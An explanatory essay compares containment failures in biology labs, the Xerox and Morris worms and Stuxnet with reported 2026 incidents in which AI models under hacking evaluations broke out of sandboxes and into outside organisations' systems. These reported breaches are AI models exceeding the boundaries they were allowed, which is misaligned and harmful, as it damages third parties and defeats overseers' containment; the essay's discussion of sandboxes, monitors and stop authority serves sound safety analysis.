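# What computer worms and laboratory escapes teach about containing AI agent experiments

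## Contained experiments and how they are judged

Researchers who study things that spread or act by themselves usually put barriers around them first. Work done behind such barriers is a contained experiment. A virus can infect the person who handles it. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person starting each copy, can reach machines its author never thought of. An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself to complete a task, using tools such as a command line or a browser, and it may take steps that nobody foresaw.

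Containment has failed in microbiology, computing and, most recently, AI. Smallpox, SARS, foot-and-mouth disease and live anthrax all got out of laboratories between 1978 and 2015. On 21 July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic, another leading developer, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had reached the internet during tests and broken into three outside organisations. The older escapes are worth revisiting because microbiologists have decades of accident inquiries to draw on, while AI developers have only a few months of them.

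Containment means the physical, technical and procedural barriers used to keep an experiment's effects inside a chosen boundary. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines it more narrowly, as the physical design and working practices that protect staff, their surroundings and the community from biological agents. Both definitions include what people do as well as what they build, so they cover a rule about who holds the key as well as the locked door.

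An escape is any crossing of the boundary that the people running the work did not intend, whether or not it causes harm. WHO similarly separates an incident, which may or may not lead to harm, from an accident, which does. Counting crossings instead of injuries makes sense because the same leak can infect nobody or start an epidemic, depending largely on luck. A near miss is a failure of one or more barriers that ends, through someone's action or luck, before it causes any harm outside. An escape can also be a near miss, as when a virus leaves the building on a worker's sleeve and dies there.

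### A test network, a laboratory and a sandbox

The simplest contained experiment in computing uses a test network, a group of computers connected only to one another, where a program can misbehave without affecting outsiders. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a looser set-up at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where over 100 computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. The worm looked for idle machines and copied itself onto them, so that one computation could use many computers at once. Colleagues used these machines again in the morning, so containment had to protect their work. Shoch and Hupp left out of the worm the software it would have needed to write to a local disk. The computers were also designed so that nobody could seize a running one over the network, which meant the worm could load only after a machine accepted a request to restart.

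The name "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which "tapeworm" programs run uncontrolled in a network. People often confuse worms with viruses. *The Internet Worm Incident*, by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, defines a worm as a program that runs independently and passes on full working copies of itself, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program.

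Microbiologists have the most developed system. In the United States, they sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels, each of which includes the controls of the one before it. The requirements in the table come from *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a page by ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency.

| Level | Agents | Practices and equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No record of consistently causing disease in healthy adults | Standard microbiological practice on an open bench; lab coat, gloves and eye protection | Hand-washing sink; doors between the laboratory and the rest of the building |
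| 2 | Moderate danger if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Restricted access during work; a ventilated safety cabinet for procedures that could cause infection by splashes or aerosols; a means of decontaminating waste | Self-closing doors; eyewash |
| 3 | Possible spread through the air, with potentially lethal infection | Controlled access at all times; medical surveillance of staff; all work with infectious agents in a cabinet; respirators where necessary | Two interlocked doors; sealed windows, floors and walls; air flowing inwards from clean areas, with no recirculation of exhaust |
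| 4 | High risk of life-threatening infection through the air, with no vaccine or therapy | Change of clothes on entry and shower on exit; decontamination of everything that leaves; either a fully enclosed cabinet or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone; its own air supply, exhaust, vacuum and decontamination systems |

A biosafety level is assigned to a specific piece of work, not to a germ. The lead scientist, the institution's biosafety staff and its biosafety committee choose the level together. They consider how the germ spreads, how little of it causes disease, what the staff will do with it and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels* calls for a separate risk assessment of each experimental protocol. The levels come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical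 Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current version of an advisory manual first issued in 1984. A level describes the barriers a laboratory should have, so somebody still has to check whether the filters work that week and whether staff shower on the way out. A boundary check is a test of this kind, made before or during the work to find out whether the containment holds.

Biological material can also leave containment legitimately after inactivation, a treatment that destroys or blocks a pathogen's ability to reproduce. People then handle it with few or none of the barriers in the table, so safety depends on the treatment having worked.

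The equivalent of a laboratory for AI agents is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent's actions should have no outside effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The model decides on an action, such as editing a file, and the sandbox executes it while restricting what code can run and what that code can access. For some tasks, OpenAI cuts off internet access entirely. Even then, it used to let models install software packages from an internal service, because many tasks are impossible without them. Laboratories also need openings, because air, waste, samples and staff have to pass in and out. Any working experiment therefore has deliberate gaps in its boundary, and someone has to guard each one.

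### Hacking tests with the safeguards off

Developers test their models for hacking skill to learn what protection the released version needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag task. In Anthropic's version, the model receives a fictional scenario and learns that a secret, the "flag", is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag, and the instructions don't specify a method. An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at one such task, together with its transcript.

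The number of runs has grown greatly. Anthropic began with 40 challenges in February 2025. In July 2026 it searched 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In August it found more transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and a fourth incident among them.

Publicly released models have extra protection, including monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect misuse). OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their hacking tests with less protection because the tests are meant to measure the underlying model. If a classifier is running, a low score could mean either that the model cannot hack or that the classifier stopped it. A developer who cannot tell which does not know what an attacker would gain by bypassing the classifier. Virologists work with live virus for a similar reason.

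Although other safeguards were off, Anthropic's models kept their safety training, which teaches them to refuse or abandon harmful actions. But a capture-the-flag task has few cues to trigger a refusal. The model was instructed to attack and told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Test designers deliberately make such simulations realistic, so looking real is weak evidence that a target is real. An agent that reaches someone's real server may have no clear sign that it has left the simulation.

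When a model is tested without its release safeguards, the sandbox is the only barrier left. Anthropic says such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The company also judged that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents it disclosed that July, the earliest from April.

Two features of hacking tests make this problem worse. First, they measure skill at breaking into computers, and a sandbox is made of computers. The models that score best are therefore also the most likely to find a way out, whereas a virus in a safety cabinet does not search for gaps in the seal. Second, AI developers run the test to find out what the model can do, so they have to choose the containment before they have the measurement that should determine it. A biosafety committee can usually look up how a pathogen spreads and how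 much of it causes disease before choosing a containment level.

It is less clear that the tests had to rely so heavily on containment alone. A classifier that blocks an attack spoils the measurement, but a monitor that only observes, and alerts a person when traffic leaves the sandbox, does not. Anthropic listed real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs among the measures that would have revealed its problem sooner, along with careful checks of every internet path before the tests began. The scientific case for removing safeguards applies to those that interfere with the model's performance, but not obviously to the others.

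### Three questions for every escape

Escapes from such different places need a common set of questions:

1. What barrier did people assume they had, and how did it fail?
2. What was the first signal that something was wrong, and who understood it?
3. What did people change afterwards, and did escapes then become rarer?

A barrier can fail because a model gets past it or because it was never there. OpenAI's models got past existing controls. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and machines they believed were isolated had a live internet connection all along. Stronger controls would help with the first kind of failure, but the second called for checking that the machines were actually isolated.

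Often one person sees a signal and a different person understands it some weeks later. OpenAI found afterwards that one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May 2026. The people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not understand what was happening. Understanding a signal is also of limited use to someone who cannot act on it. Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or system to halt the work at once and to refuse its restart. For each escape, it is worth finding out whether anyone who understood the signal had this authority.

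Whether the changes worked is the hardest thing to establish. Organisations nearly always change something after an accident, and a quiet decade afterwards looks like success. But if a laboratory tightened its rules and also gave up most of its work with the pathogen, the quiet may owe nothing to the rules. Recurrence therefore means a later escape of the same general kind, counted against exposure, the amount of risky work in which an escape could have happened. Laboratory-years are one unit of exposure and evaluation runs are another. (Biosafety manuals use "exposure" for a person's contact with a germ, which is a different thing.)

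### How far the cases can be compared

Only some of the cases were accidents in contained research. The Xerox worm was one, as were the pathogen escapes: smallpox in Birmingham in 1978, SARS in Asian laboratories in 2003 and 2004, foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright in England in 2007, and the American anthrax shipments discovered in 2014 and 2015. The AI incidents of 2026 also belong in this group, because the developers believed they were testing inside a boundary.

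The Morris worm of November 1988 had no such boundary. Its author released it on the live Internet, then some 60,000 computers, and its only restraint was a limit in its own code on how copies would build up on a machine. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was a weapon against Iran's uranium enrichment, and its makers built in several limits on its spread. Both cases show how limits hold up when they are built into the thing they are supposed to limit, though neither shows how to run a laboratory. AI developers depend on something similar when they train a model to stop once it detects that its target is real. For these two programs, an escape means spread beyond what the author or makers appear to have wanted, which is harder to establish than whether a virus has left a laboratory.

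Laboratory escapes, worms and AI agents also leave different kinds of evidence. A laboratory escape may first be noticed when someone falls ill days later. The Morris worm slowed computers within hours, and thousands of administrators saw it. An AI agent leaves a transcript of nearly everything it did, which is a far better record than virologists get, but it helps only if someone reads it.

The selection of cases is also biased. Escapes that caused harm or embarrassment led to inquiries and published accounts, but unnoticed escapes and the many experiments whose containment held left nothing to study. The cases can show how barriers fail, but estimating how often they fail would require separate figures for exposure.

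COVID-19 is not among the laboratory cases above. In those cases, investigators tied the infection or the live material to a laboratory, even where they never settled the exact route out. The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved, so no one can say which barrier failed, or whether there was a barrier at all. WHO's 27-member advisory group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). China had not supplied the early genetic sequences WHO asked for, nor details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets and of safety conditions in the city's laboratories, so WHO's director-general kept every hypothesis open, including a laboratory leak. In *COVID's origins*, Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026) repeated on behalf of 23 of the 27 advisers that most of the peer-reviewed evidence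 supports an animal origin, but that when, where and how the virus entered the human population remains uncertain. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. The argument intensified again in July 2026 after the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, formerly the US government's leading infectious-disease official, as Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?*.

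## The Xerox worm and the Morris worm

The worms that Xerox researchers built in the late 1970s did harmless and sometimes useful jobs. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another kept a list of wake-up calls and rang people's telephones, and a third used as many as 120 computers to test their network connections. Each worm had one segment per computer, and the segments regularly sent each other status reports. When a segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and replaced it by copying the program to another idle machine.

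One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to exercise this mechanism. The next morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted one, it ran briefly until the worm took it over, then crashed again. Their best guess was that a copy of the worm had become corrupted while moving between machines and could not start properly. Each computer that received it crashed, which left the worm still one segment short, so it kept searching for another machine.

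Some of the computers stood in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones were still running the worm. But Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent out a packet that made every running copy halt, whatever it was doing. That ended the spread and left what they called "100 dead machines scattered around the building". Nobody could restart a crashed computer over the network, so someone had to restart each one in person.

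The stop worked even though nobody understood the fault, which Shoch and Hupp never fully explained. They did find other ways for a worm to outgrow its limits. If somebody disconnected the repeater in the middle of the network cable, for example, each half of a two-segment worm lost contact with the other and recruited a replacement. Reconnecting the cable then left two worms on the network instead of one.

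They made the segments exchange more information and programmed each segment to shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, logged what each segment did, and could shrink or kill any worm that grew past a set size. By their account, the worms then ran flawlessly, some for weeks and one for over a month. The paper doesn't count runs before and after the changes, so the improvement is hard to measure. Still, the worm watcher addressed a real weakness because it could limit a faulty worm without relying on the worm to limit itself.

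### The night of 2 November 1988

The Morris worm had no emergency stop. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote it, and the owners of the computers it entered had not agreed to run it. It could run only on VAX and Sun 3 computers that used the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. It got in through a debugging feature in the mail program, through a bug in "finger" (a service that gives out information about a computer's users), by guessing passwords, and by exploiting settings that let users of one machine log in to another without a password.

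Several people had told the Berkeley developers about the debugging feature years before the worm. Seeley adds in *A Tour of the Worm* that an administrator at Santa Cruz had written to Berkeley about the finger bug after a similar break-in in May 1988, but nobody at Berkeley appreciated how serious it was.

Spafford pieced together most of the times below from emails and logs. All are Eastern time, and clock errors make some of them approximate.

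| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 2 November, about 17:00 | The worm runs on a machine at Cornell |
| About 18:00 | It reaches a public-access machine at MIT |
| 21:00 | Staff at Stanford discover it |
| 22:04 | It enters a gateway machine at Berkeley, where two researchers soon notice the unusual load |
| 23:40 | Berkeley staff identify two of its routes and start closing network services |
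| Thursday 3 November, 00:21 | It enters Princeton's main computer, which crashes under the load |
| 02:38 | Peter Yee, working at Berkeley, posts a public warning |
| 03:34 | An anonymous warning leaves Harvard |
| 05:54 | Keith Bostic of Berkeley sends out a repair for the mail program |
| 11:30 | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between the research network ARPANET and the military network MILNET |
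| 14:50 | Purdue staff find that machines with the repaired mail program have caught the worm again |
| 19:19 | Bostic sends out repairs for both mail and finger, but they become corrupted on the way |
| 21:20 | Purdue staff confirm a simple way to block the worm |
| Friday 4 November, 05:00 | A team at MIT finishes reconstructing the program |
| 11:00 | The military mail links reopen |

The worm's origin is less certain than the table suggests. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the MIT team, cites mail logs that show someone at Cornell testing the mail attack from 19 October. Others thought Morris had logged in to the MIT machine from Cornell and released the worm from it.

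### Why the limiter failed

Seeley reconstructed the worm's limit on copies, its limiter, from the decompiled code, that is, from the running program translated back into something a person could read. It worked as follows:

1. A new copy started up and tried to infect at least one other computer.
2. With a chance of one in seven, it skipped the remaining steps and became "immortal", meaning that it never had to quit.
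3. Otherwise it tried to contact a copy already on the same machine. If none answered, it carried on and listened for later arrivals.
4. If a copy did answer, the two in effect tossed a coin, and the loser marked itself to quit.
5. The loser kept working until it had tried a good number of passwords, and only then exited.

Spafford suggested that the one-in-seven exception was meant to stop administrators from blocking the worm with a decoy that answered like an existing copy and so made new copies quit. The appeals court in Morris's case later gave much the same explanation. The Xerox designers had made sure that someone outside the worm could stop it, whereas Morris weakened his own limiter to prevent outsiders from doing so.

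Suppose that 28 copies an hour arrive at one computer. That rate is realistic, since a machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours, or about 30 an hour. Of the 28, four skip the check and stay for good. Each of the other 24 finds a copy already running, and one of the two is marked to quit. If we assume that a marked copy takes half an hour to finish its work, about 12 marked copies are still running at any moment, along with one survivor.

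| Hours since first arrival | Copies with no limiter | Copies with Morris's limiter | Copies if every loser quit at once and none skipped the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 21 | 1 |
| 5 | 140 | 33 | 1 |

The limiter made permanent copies build up seven times more slowly, but it set no maximum. Arrivals would also have risen above 28 an hour, because copies on neighbouring machines were multiplying too, and each new copy started without its parent's record of which computers were already infected, so it attacked them again. If arrivals doubled every half-hour, they would increase eightfold in an hour and a half, more than cancelling the sevenfold reduction.

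Spafford thought the immortal copies were probably the main cause of the overload. In the example, though, the copies waiting to quit outnumber the immortal ones for the first three hours, and many real machines failed sooner than that. Eichin and Rochlis also found that the check failed, and the copies carried on, if several copies started within seconds of each other or the computer was slow to respond. Overloaded computers are slow to respond, so the limiter worked worst on them.

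The worm reached the University of Utah's central computer science machine at 23:49 on Wednesday. The machine's load, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. It reached 5 after about half an hour and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. The administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the copies of the worm, but new ones pushed the load to 27 within about 20 minutes. He shut the machine down, but after it restarted the load climbed to 37 while he was still killing worms.

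Morris may not have meant the limiter to protect anyone. Seeley noted that it seemed to pace the infection so that early copies would go unnoticed. A working limiter would have spared the computers but also hidden the worm for longer.

### Who noticed, and what they thought it was

Most people first noticed that their computers had slowed down, and many blamed a familiar problem. Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab saw the worm after ten on Wednesday night and took it for a local program that had run out of control. His group killed the strange processes and went out for dinner before they realised what it was. At four in the morning, an MIT student who helped run the university's machines saw an odd log message but ignored it because he had coursework to finish. At 7:30, Spafford, at Purdue University, found his machines too overloaded for him to read his mail, which included Bostic's warning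 about the worm. He suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

The Defense Communications Agency's monitoring centres received constant reports on the state of the network, but they noticed nothing wrong because the worm's traffic looked routine and it was normal for a few computers to go down. The agency learned of the attack by telephone early on Thursday, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the record of a meeting held six days after the release. But at one laboratory of the research institute SRI, staff kept detailed audit records of the commands that ran on their machines, and a burst of unusual entries revealed the worm.

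### The warning that arrived two days late

Morris telephoned Andy Sudduth, an acquaintance at Harvard, who posted the anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning. It listed three steps to stop the worm, one of which closed the finger hole, which nobody else had publicly described yet. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the hole about four and a half hours later, but his colleagues did not read his email for more than twelve hours. Berkeley's repair for finger did not go out until that evening, so prompt delivery of Sudduth's message could have saved most of a day.

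Instead the message went from Harvard through Brown University and got stuck at a large mail relay, which its managers had shut down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at 20 hours, but the timestamps in the copy they print show that the relay received the message at 3:47 on Thursday and the next machine received it at 2:23 on Saturday, nearly 47 hours later. Seeley also puts the delay at almost two days. By Friday evening administrators had largely cleared the worm from the network.

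Even if the message had arrived promptly, it might not have been enough. Readers could not check an unsigned message, and Sudduth ended this one by saying he hoped the whole thing was a hoax. He later explained that he left it unsigned because he did not want to answer questions about how he knew.

### Three universities take the worm apart

Volunteers made the repairs. The group at Berkeley that maintained the affected version of Unix had the source code, and about 40 prominent system administrators happened to be in town for its annual workshop. The group published its first repair within about eight hours of finding the worm. The repair covered only the mail program, but it came with advice to rename the tools that turn source code into runnable programs. The worm needed those tools to build itself on each new machine, so renaming them prevented it from spreading to that machine by any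 route.

At MIT, students captured a running copy of the worm and began decoding it on Thursday evening. The team divided up the program and had it decompiled by five in the morning. Meanwhile, colleagues set up a small "virus net" where they could watch the worm run. They considered cutting this test network off completely, but their workstations needed file servers and other network services, and building a self-sufficient system would have taken time. They settled for a bridge that filtered traffic between the test network and the rest of the network. The worm promptly tried to reach every gateway that the test machine knew about. The team had accepted an incomplete boundary because a complete one was inconvenient, though Eichin and Rochlis say that it could have isolated the test network fully had it judged the risk to others too great.

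Spafford became the main distributor of news. At 8:18 on Thursday he forwarded Bostic's warning to more than 30 administrators, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm. The exchange grew into a mailing list with over 300 members. His colleagues at Purdue found that they could block infection without changing any system software by making a directory with the same name as a file the worm needed to create. Before the end of the year, he wrote up the program in the 41-page *The Internet Worm Program* (1988).

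### Disconnecting kept the fixes out

Many administrators responded by disconnecting their sites from the network. Eichin and Rochlis rated full isolation as simple to carry out and very effective at stopping the worm at the isolated site. Switching off only the mail was far worse, because it blocked the emailed instructions for removing the worm while leaving the worm's other routes open. Any sites that received their mail through the affected site lost it too. The message that Spafford sent at 8:18 did not reach the University of Maryland until nine that evening.

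Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory did not get the first repair until Thursday evening. By then they had heard conflicting advice, much of it passed along by people without technical training, and they had no Unix expert on site to judge it. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, which is partly why their teams could work together. But staying connected was safer for them than for most sites, which lacked the expertise to stop the worm alone. Some sites were still offline three weeks later because their managers doubted their systems were secure.

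The underlying problem was that the network carried both the worm and the response to it. Spafford recalled in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) that people whose computers went down often lost their telephone lists too.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected, and the figure of 6,000 that accounts often give is based on a guess. On Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000 were infected. The total of 60,000 came from a conference talk the month before. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10 per cent "was a pure guess". Some journalists explained that applying MIT's rate to the whole Internet would give up to 6,000 infected computers, while others just reported at least 6,000.

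Only certain computers were vulnerable, so no single site's infection rate could represent the whole network. At one SRI centre with over 120 machines, between a third and a half were infected. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in twelve hours, and all of them failed. According to the technology site Make Tech Easier, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also objected that not every site had MIT's proportion of vulnerable machines.

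Other estimates are not much more reliable. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and security researcher at Harvard, told the post-mortem meeting that the worm had infected about 1,000 computers by 4 a.m. on Thursday. Spafford wrote in 1989 that it had affected less than 5 per cent of the network, or under 3,000 machines, but in 2003 he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000 "based on some estimates". The true number was probably in the low thousands, and 6,000 is better treated as a rough upper figure than as a measurement.

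The total cost is just as hard to work out. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* reports that clean-up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents. The worm destroyed no files, so most of the cost was staff time. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent an estimated 500 working hours on the incident, although the worm had attacked only one or two of its machines, because staff had to make sure it had gone no further.

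### What the responses were meant to change

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, called the post-mortem meeting for 8 November. The participants unanimously agreed on eleven recommendations, including a coordination centre that people could reach at any hour, a team of specialists ready to analyse malicious programs, and a bank of telephone lines that would broadcast repairs if the network failed. They also wanted a way to check that a repair was genuine, since administrators had been installing code from strangers during the attack.

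A centre was set up only after another incident. On 29 November an intruder broke into a computer on MILNET, and officials again cut the network's links with ARPANET. The Defense Communications Agency described the disconnection as a test, which added to two days of confusion. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), later the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT was meant to give people one place to report an emergency and to put them in touch with volunteer experts, but it covered only ARPANET and MILNET. Its staff told Spafford that they hoped the other networks would form similar teams, and he worried that this might produce rivalry and make a joint response harder.

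In its June 1989 report, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, the GAO pointed out that many agencies and universities each ran part of the Internet, and no single organisation was responsible for security across it. The GAO recommended that the president's science adviser arrange for an interagency group to act as the focal point for security. This was meant to settle who was in charge before the next attack, whereas CERT was there to help once an attack had begun.

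Cornell's inquiry into Morris's conduct, which the provost published in February 1989, identified him as the worm's author. It found that his actions were unethical and broke university policy, and that his past experience should have taught him better. It recommended a punishment that would not wreck his career, and Cornell suspended him for at least a year. Several years later he applied to return, and the university turned him down.

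Federal prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law made it a felony to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation if doing so prevented their authorised use and caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris did not deny writing and releasing the worm, but argued that he had not intended any damage. A jury convicted him on 22 January 1990. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,500, but no prison time.

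In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court upheld Morris's conviction. It ruled that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove that he intended the harm. Someone who wrote a worm therefore could not escape conviction by showing that its limiter had failed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The prosecution was supposed to deter others, but Spafford judged in 2003 that the effect had probably been "minimal, at best".

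## Stuxnet's spread beyond its target

Stuxnet was a worm designed to wreck machinery its creators could not reach. Its target was Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the equipment, and engineers program them from Windows computers with Siemens software called Step 7. The control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to travel between Windows computers, over local networks and on USB sticks, until it reached one that programmed the right controllers. It then rewrote the controllers' instructions.

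CyberScoop (2025) noted that independent reports attribute the operation to the US and Israeli governments. Kim Zetter, the journalist who wrote the Stuxnet history *Countdown to Zero Day*, described the sabotage at a congressional hearing in July 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). An early version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. Later versions ran the centrifuges too fast for 15 minutes and, at another time, slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. Meanwhile, the worm replayed old, normal readings to the control room. The engineers knew they had a problem with the centrifuges but could not find the cause, because their readings and their inspections of the controllers both passed through infected computers.

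The hearing's chairman said that Stuxnet had reportedly destroyed 1,000 centrifuges. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner was more cautious. He wrote in *To kill a centrifuge* that nobody knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems in inspectors' reports on Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

### Limits on damage and limits on spread

The security company Symantec analyzed the worm in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). The 2009 and 2010 versions sabotaged equipment only if they found a particular model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran, and the motors had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Even then, the worm monitored the system for nearly two weeks before starting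 the sabotage. Stuxnet's developers also put several limits on how it copied itself.

| Limit | What it restricted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Check for the right controllers and motors | Sabotage | Copying to other Windows computers |
| Deletion from a USB stick after three infections | Copies from one stick | The number of sticks, and copying over networks |
| No new USB sticks once an infection was 21 days old | How long one computer could infect sticks | Whatever happened in those three weeks |
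| Expiry on 24 June 2012 | How long the worm could spread | How far it spread before then |

The check on sabotage seems to have worked. Zetter testified that the worm damaged no other systems, and that its developers had tested the attack on a makeshift set of centrifuges of the same design as Iran's. Testing how the worm would spread through Iranian companies' laptops and USB sticks would have been much harder.

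A limit of three infections per stick still allows an outbreak to grow very fast. If each infected computer passes the worm to just one stick, and that stick infects three more computers before its copy disappears, new infections triple at every step. Counting the original computer, the total is 9,841 after eight steps and 29,524 after nine. Such a limit ends an outbreak only if each infected computer infects, on average, fewer than one other. Like the Morris worm's limiter, it could slow the copying without setting a maximum on total infections.

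Stuxnet's developers had a partial equivalent of the Xerox emergency stop. Infected computers with internet access reported to two servers, which could send back new code, and the program contained a routine for removing itself. In principle, the developers could have told those computers to run it. Computers without internet access would have received the instruction only if another infected computer on the same local network passed it on. Symantec did not detect the developers sending any further programs.

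### Giving up control for reach

The oldest known version of Stuxnet, which Symantec's researchers numbered 0.5, spread much more narrowly than later versions. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, compares them.

| Version | Earliest firm date | How it spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by 15 November 2007 | Only inside Step 7 project files, the folders where engineers keep their controller programs |
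| 1.001 | Compiled on 22 June 2009 | Project files, ordinary USB sticks and several routes across local networks |
| 1.100 | Compiled on 1 March 2010 | As before, but a USB stick could infect a computer as soon as someone viewed its contents |
| 1.101 | Compiled on 14 April 2010 | As in March, with a later date for spreading by USB stick to stop |

Version 0.5 spread only when people opened or shared an infected project, which largely confined it to those who worked with Siemens controllers. This gave its developers some control over where it went, but they had to wait for the right engineer to handle the right file. Twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, they compiled a successor that could infect ordinary office computers and use them to reach other machines. McDonald and colleagues inferred from the change that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its developers'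 goals.

Spreading more widely gave Stuxnet more chances to reach a computer that was never connected to a network, but each new route also worked in every other company that used Windows. Zetter testified that the attackers "got reckless" and added too many ways to spread, which led to the worm's discovery. The change in April 2010 supports that judgement, because the attackers were relaxing one of their own limits.

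Even the narrow version spread far, and its expiry date stopped it from spreading further without removing existing copies. Years after that date, Symantec still found a small number of dormant copies in project files around the world, according to a summary also titled *Stuxnet 0.5*.

### Ten infections and 12,000 descendants

Whenever Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the machine's name, its network domain and the time to a log inside the program. Each new copy carried this log, so anyone who recovered a copy could trace its path back to the first infected computer.

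By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 copies of Stuxnet. It used their logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, which occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The traced infections spanned 1,800 domains, and Symantec concluded that the worm had spread beyond the original organisations because they worked with partners. The March 2010 version accounted for 69 per cent of the traced infections, more than 8,000 in total, all of which began with one infected computer.

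The Russian security company Kaspersky analysed over 2,000 copies of the worm and named the probable first victims in *Stuxnet* (2014). Four were Iranian industrial automation companies. The fifth was most likely Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. The March outbreak started on the 23rd at one of the automation companies, Behpajooh in Isfahan. A month later the worm reached a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, which had links to dozens of other enterprises. Within two or three months it had spread to thousands of computers, including some in Russia and Belarus.

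Stuxnet also infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and May 2010, but neither infection spread far. The May version was almost identical to the March one, though it had less time to spread before the worm was discovered. Kaspersky's explanation is that in March the worm happened to reach an unusually well-connected customer. If so, the worm's developers could not have predicted the size of the outbreak from the code alone. Symantec warned, however, that the small number of recovered copies might have exaggerated the difference between versions.

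Symantec also counted infected computers more directly, by monitoring traffic to the worm's servers from 20 July 2010. By 29 September, about 100,000 computers had contacted them, some 60 per cent in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The true total was higher, because the count left out computers that could not reach the servers. From 22 August it included no new infections in Iran, probably because Iran had blocked the traffic. Kaspersky wrote of hundreds of thousands of computers and Zetter of millions, but Zetter added that the exact number is unknown, and neither explained how they arrived at their figure.

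The 12,000 traced infections equal about 12 per cent of the 100,000 computers in the other count. Copies of the June 2009 version are especially scarce, perhaps because newer versions had replaced them before anyone was looking. A branch of the outbreak appears in the logs only if someone recovered a copy from it, so a copy that entered an isolated plant and stayed there would be missing. Investigators cannot tell from the logs when Stuxnet entered Natanz, who carried it in or how many computers it infected there.

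### The story of the engineer's laptop

In the best-known account, the worm escaped from Natanz itself. David Sanger of the *New York Times*, citing officials, reported in 2012 that a programming error let the worm spread to an engineer's laptop inside the plant, and that it escaped when the engineer later connected the laptop to the internet. When an interviewer asked about the leak, Sanger blamed "a technological error" rather than any particular person (quoted in emptywheel's *StuxNet*).

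However, Liam O Murchu of Symantec concluded from the logs that all the infections had started outside the plant, as Grooten (2014) reported in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it*. Zetter's book also describes the worm starting at selected outside companies, and Goodin, writing for Ars Technica, contrasted that account with Sanger's. Langner had already rejected the escape story in 2013, according to Malwarebytes' *Stuxnet* (2013). He argued that the attackers infected contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's, and relied on them to carry the worm in. Schneier (2013) quotes the passage in *More on Stuxnet*.

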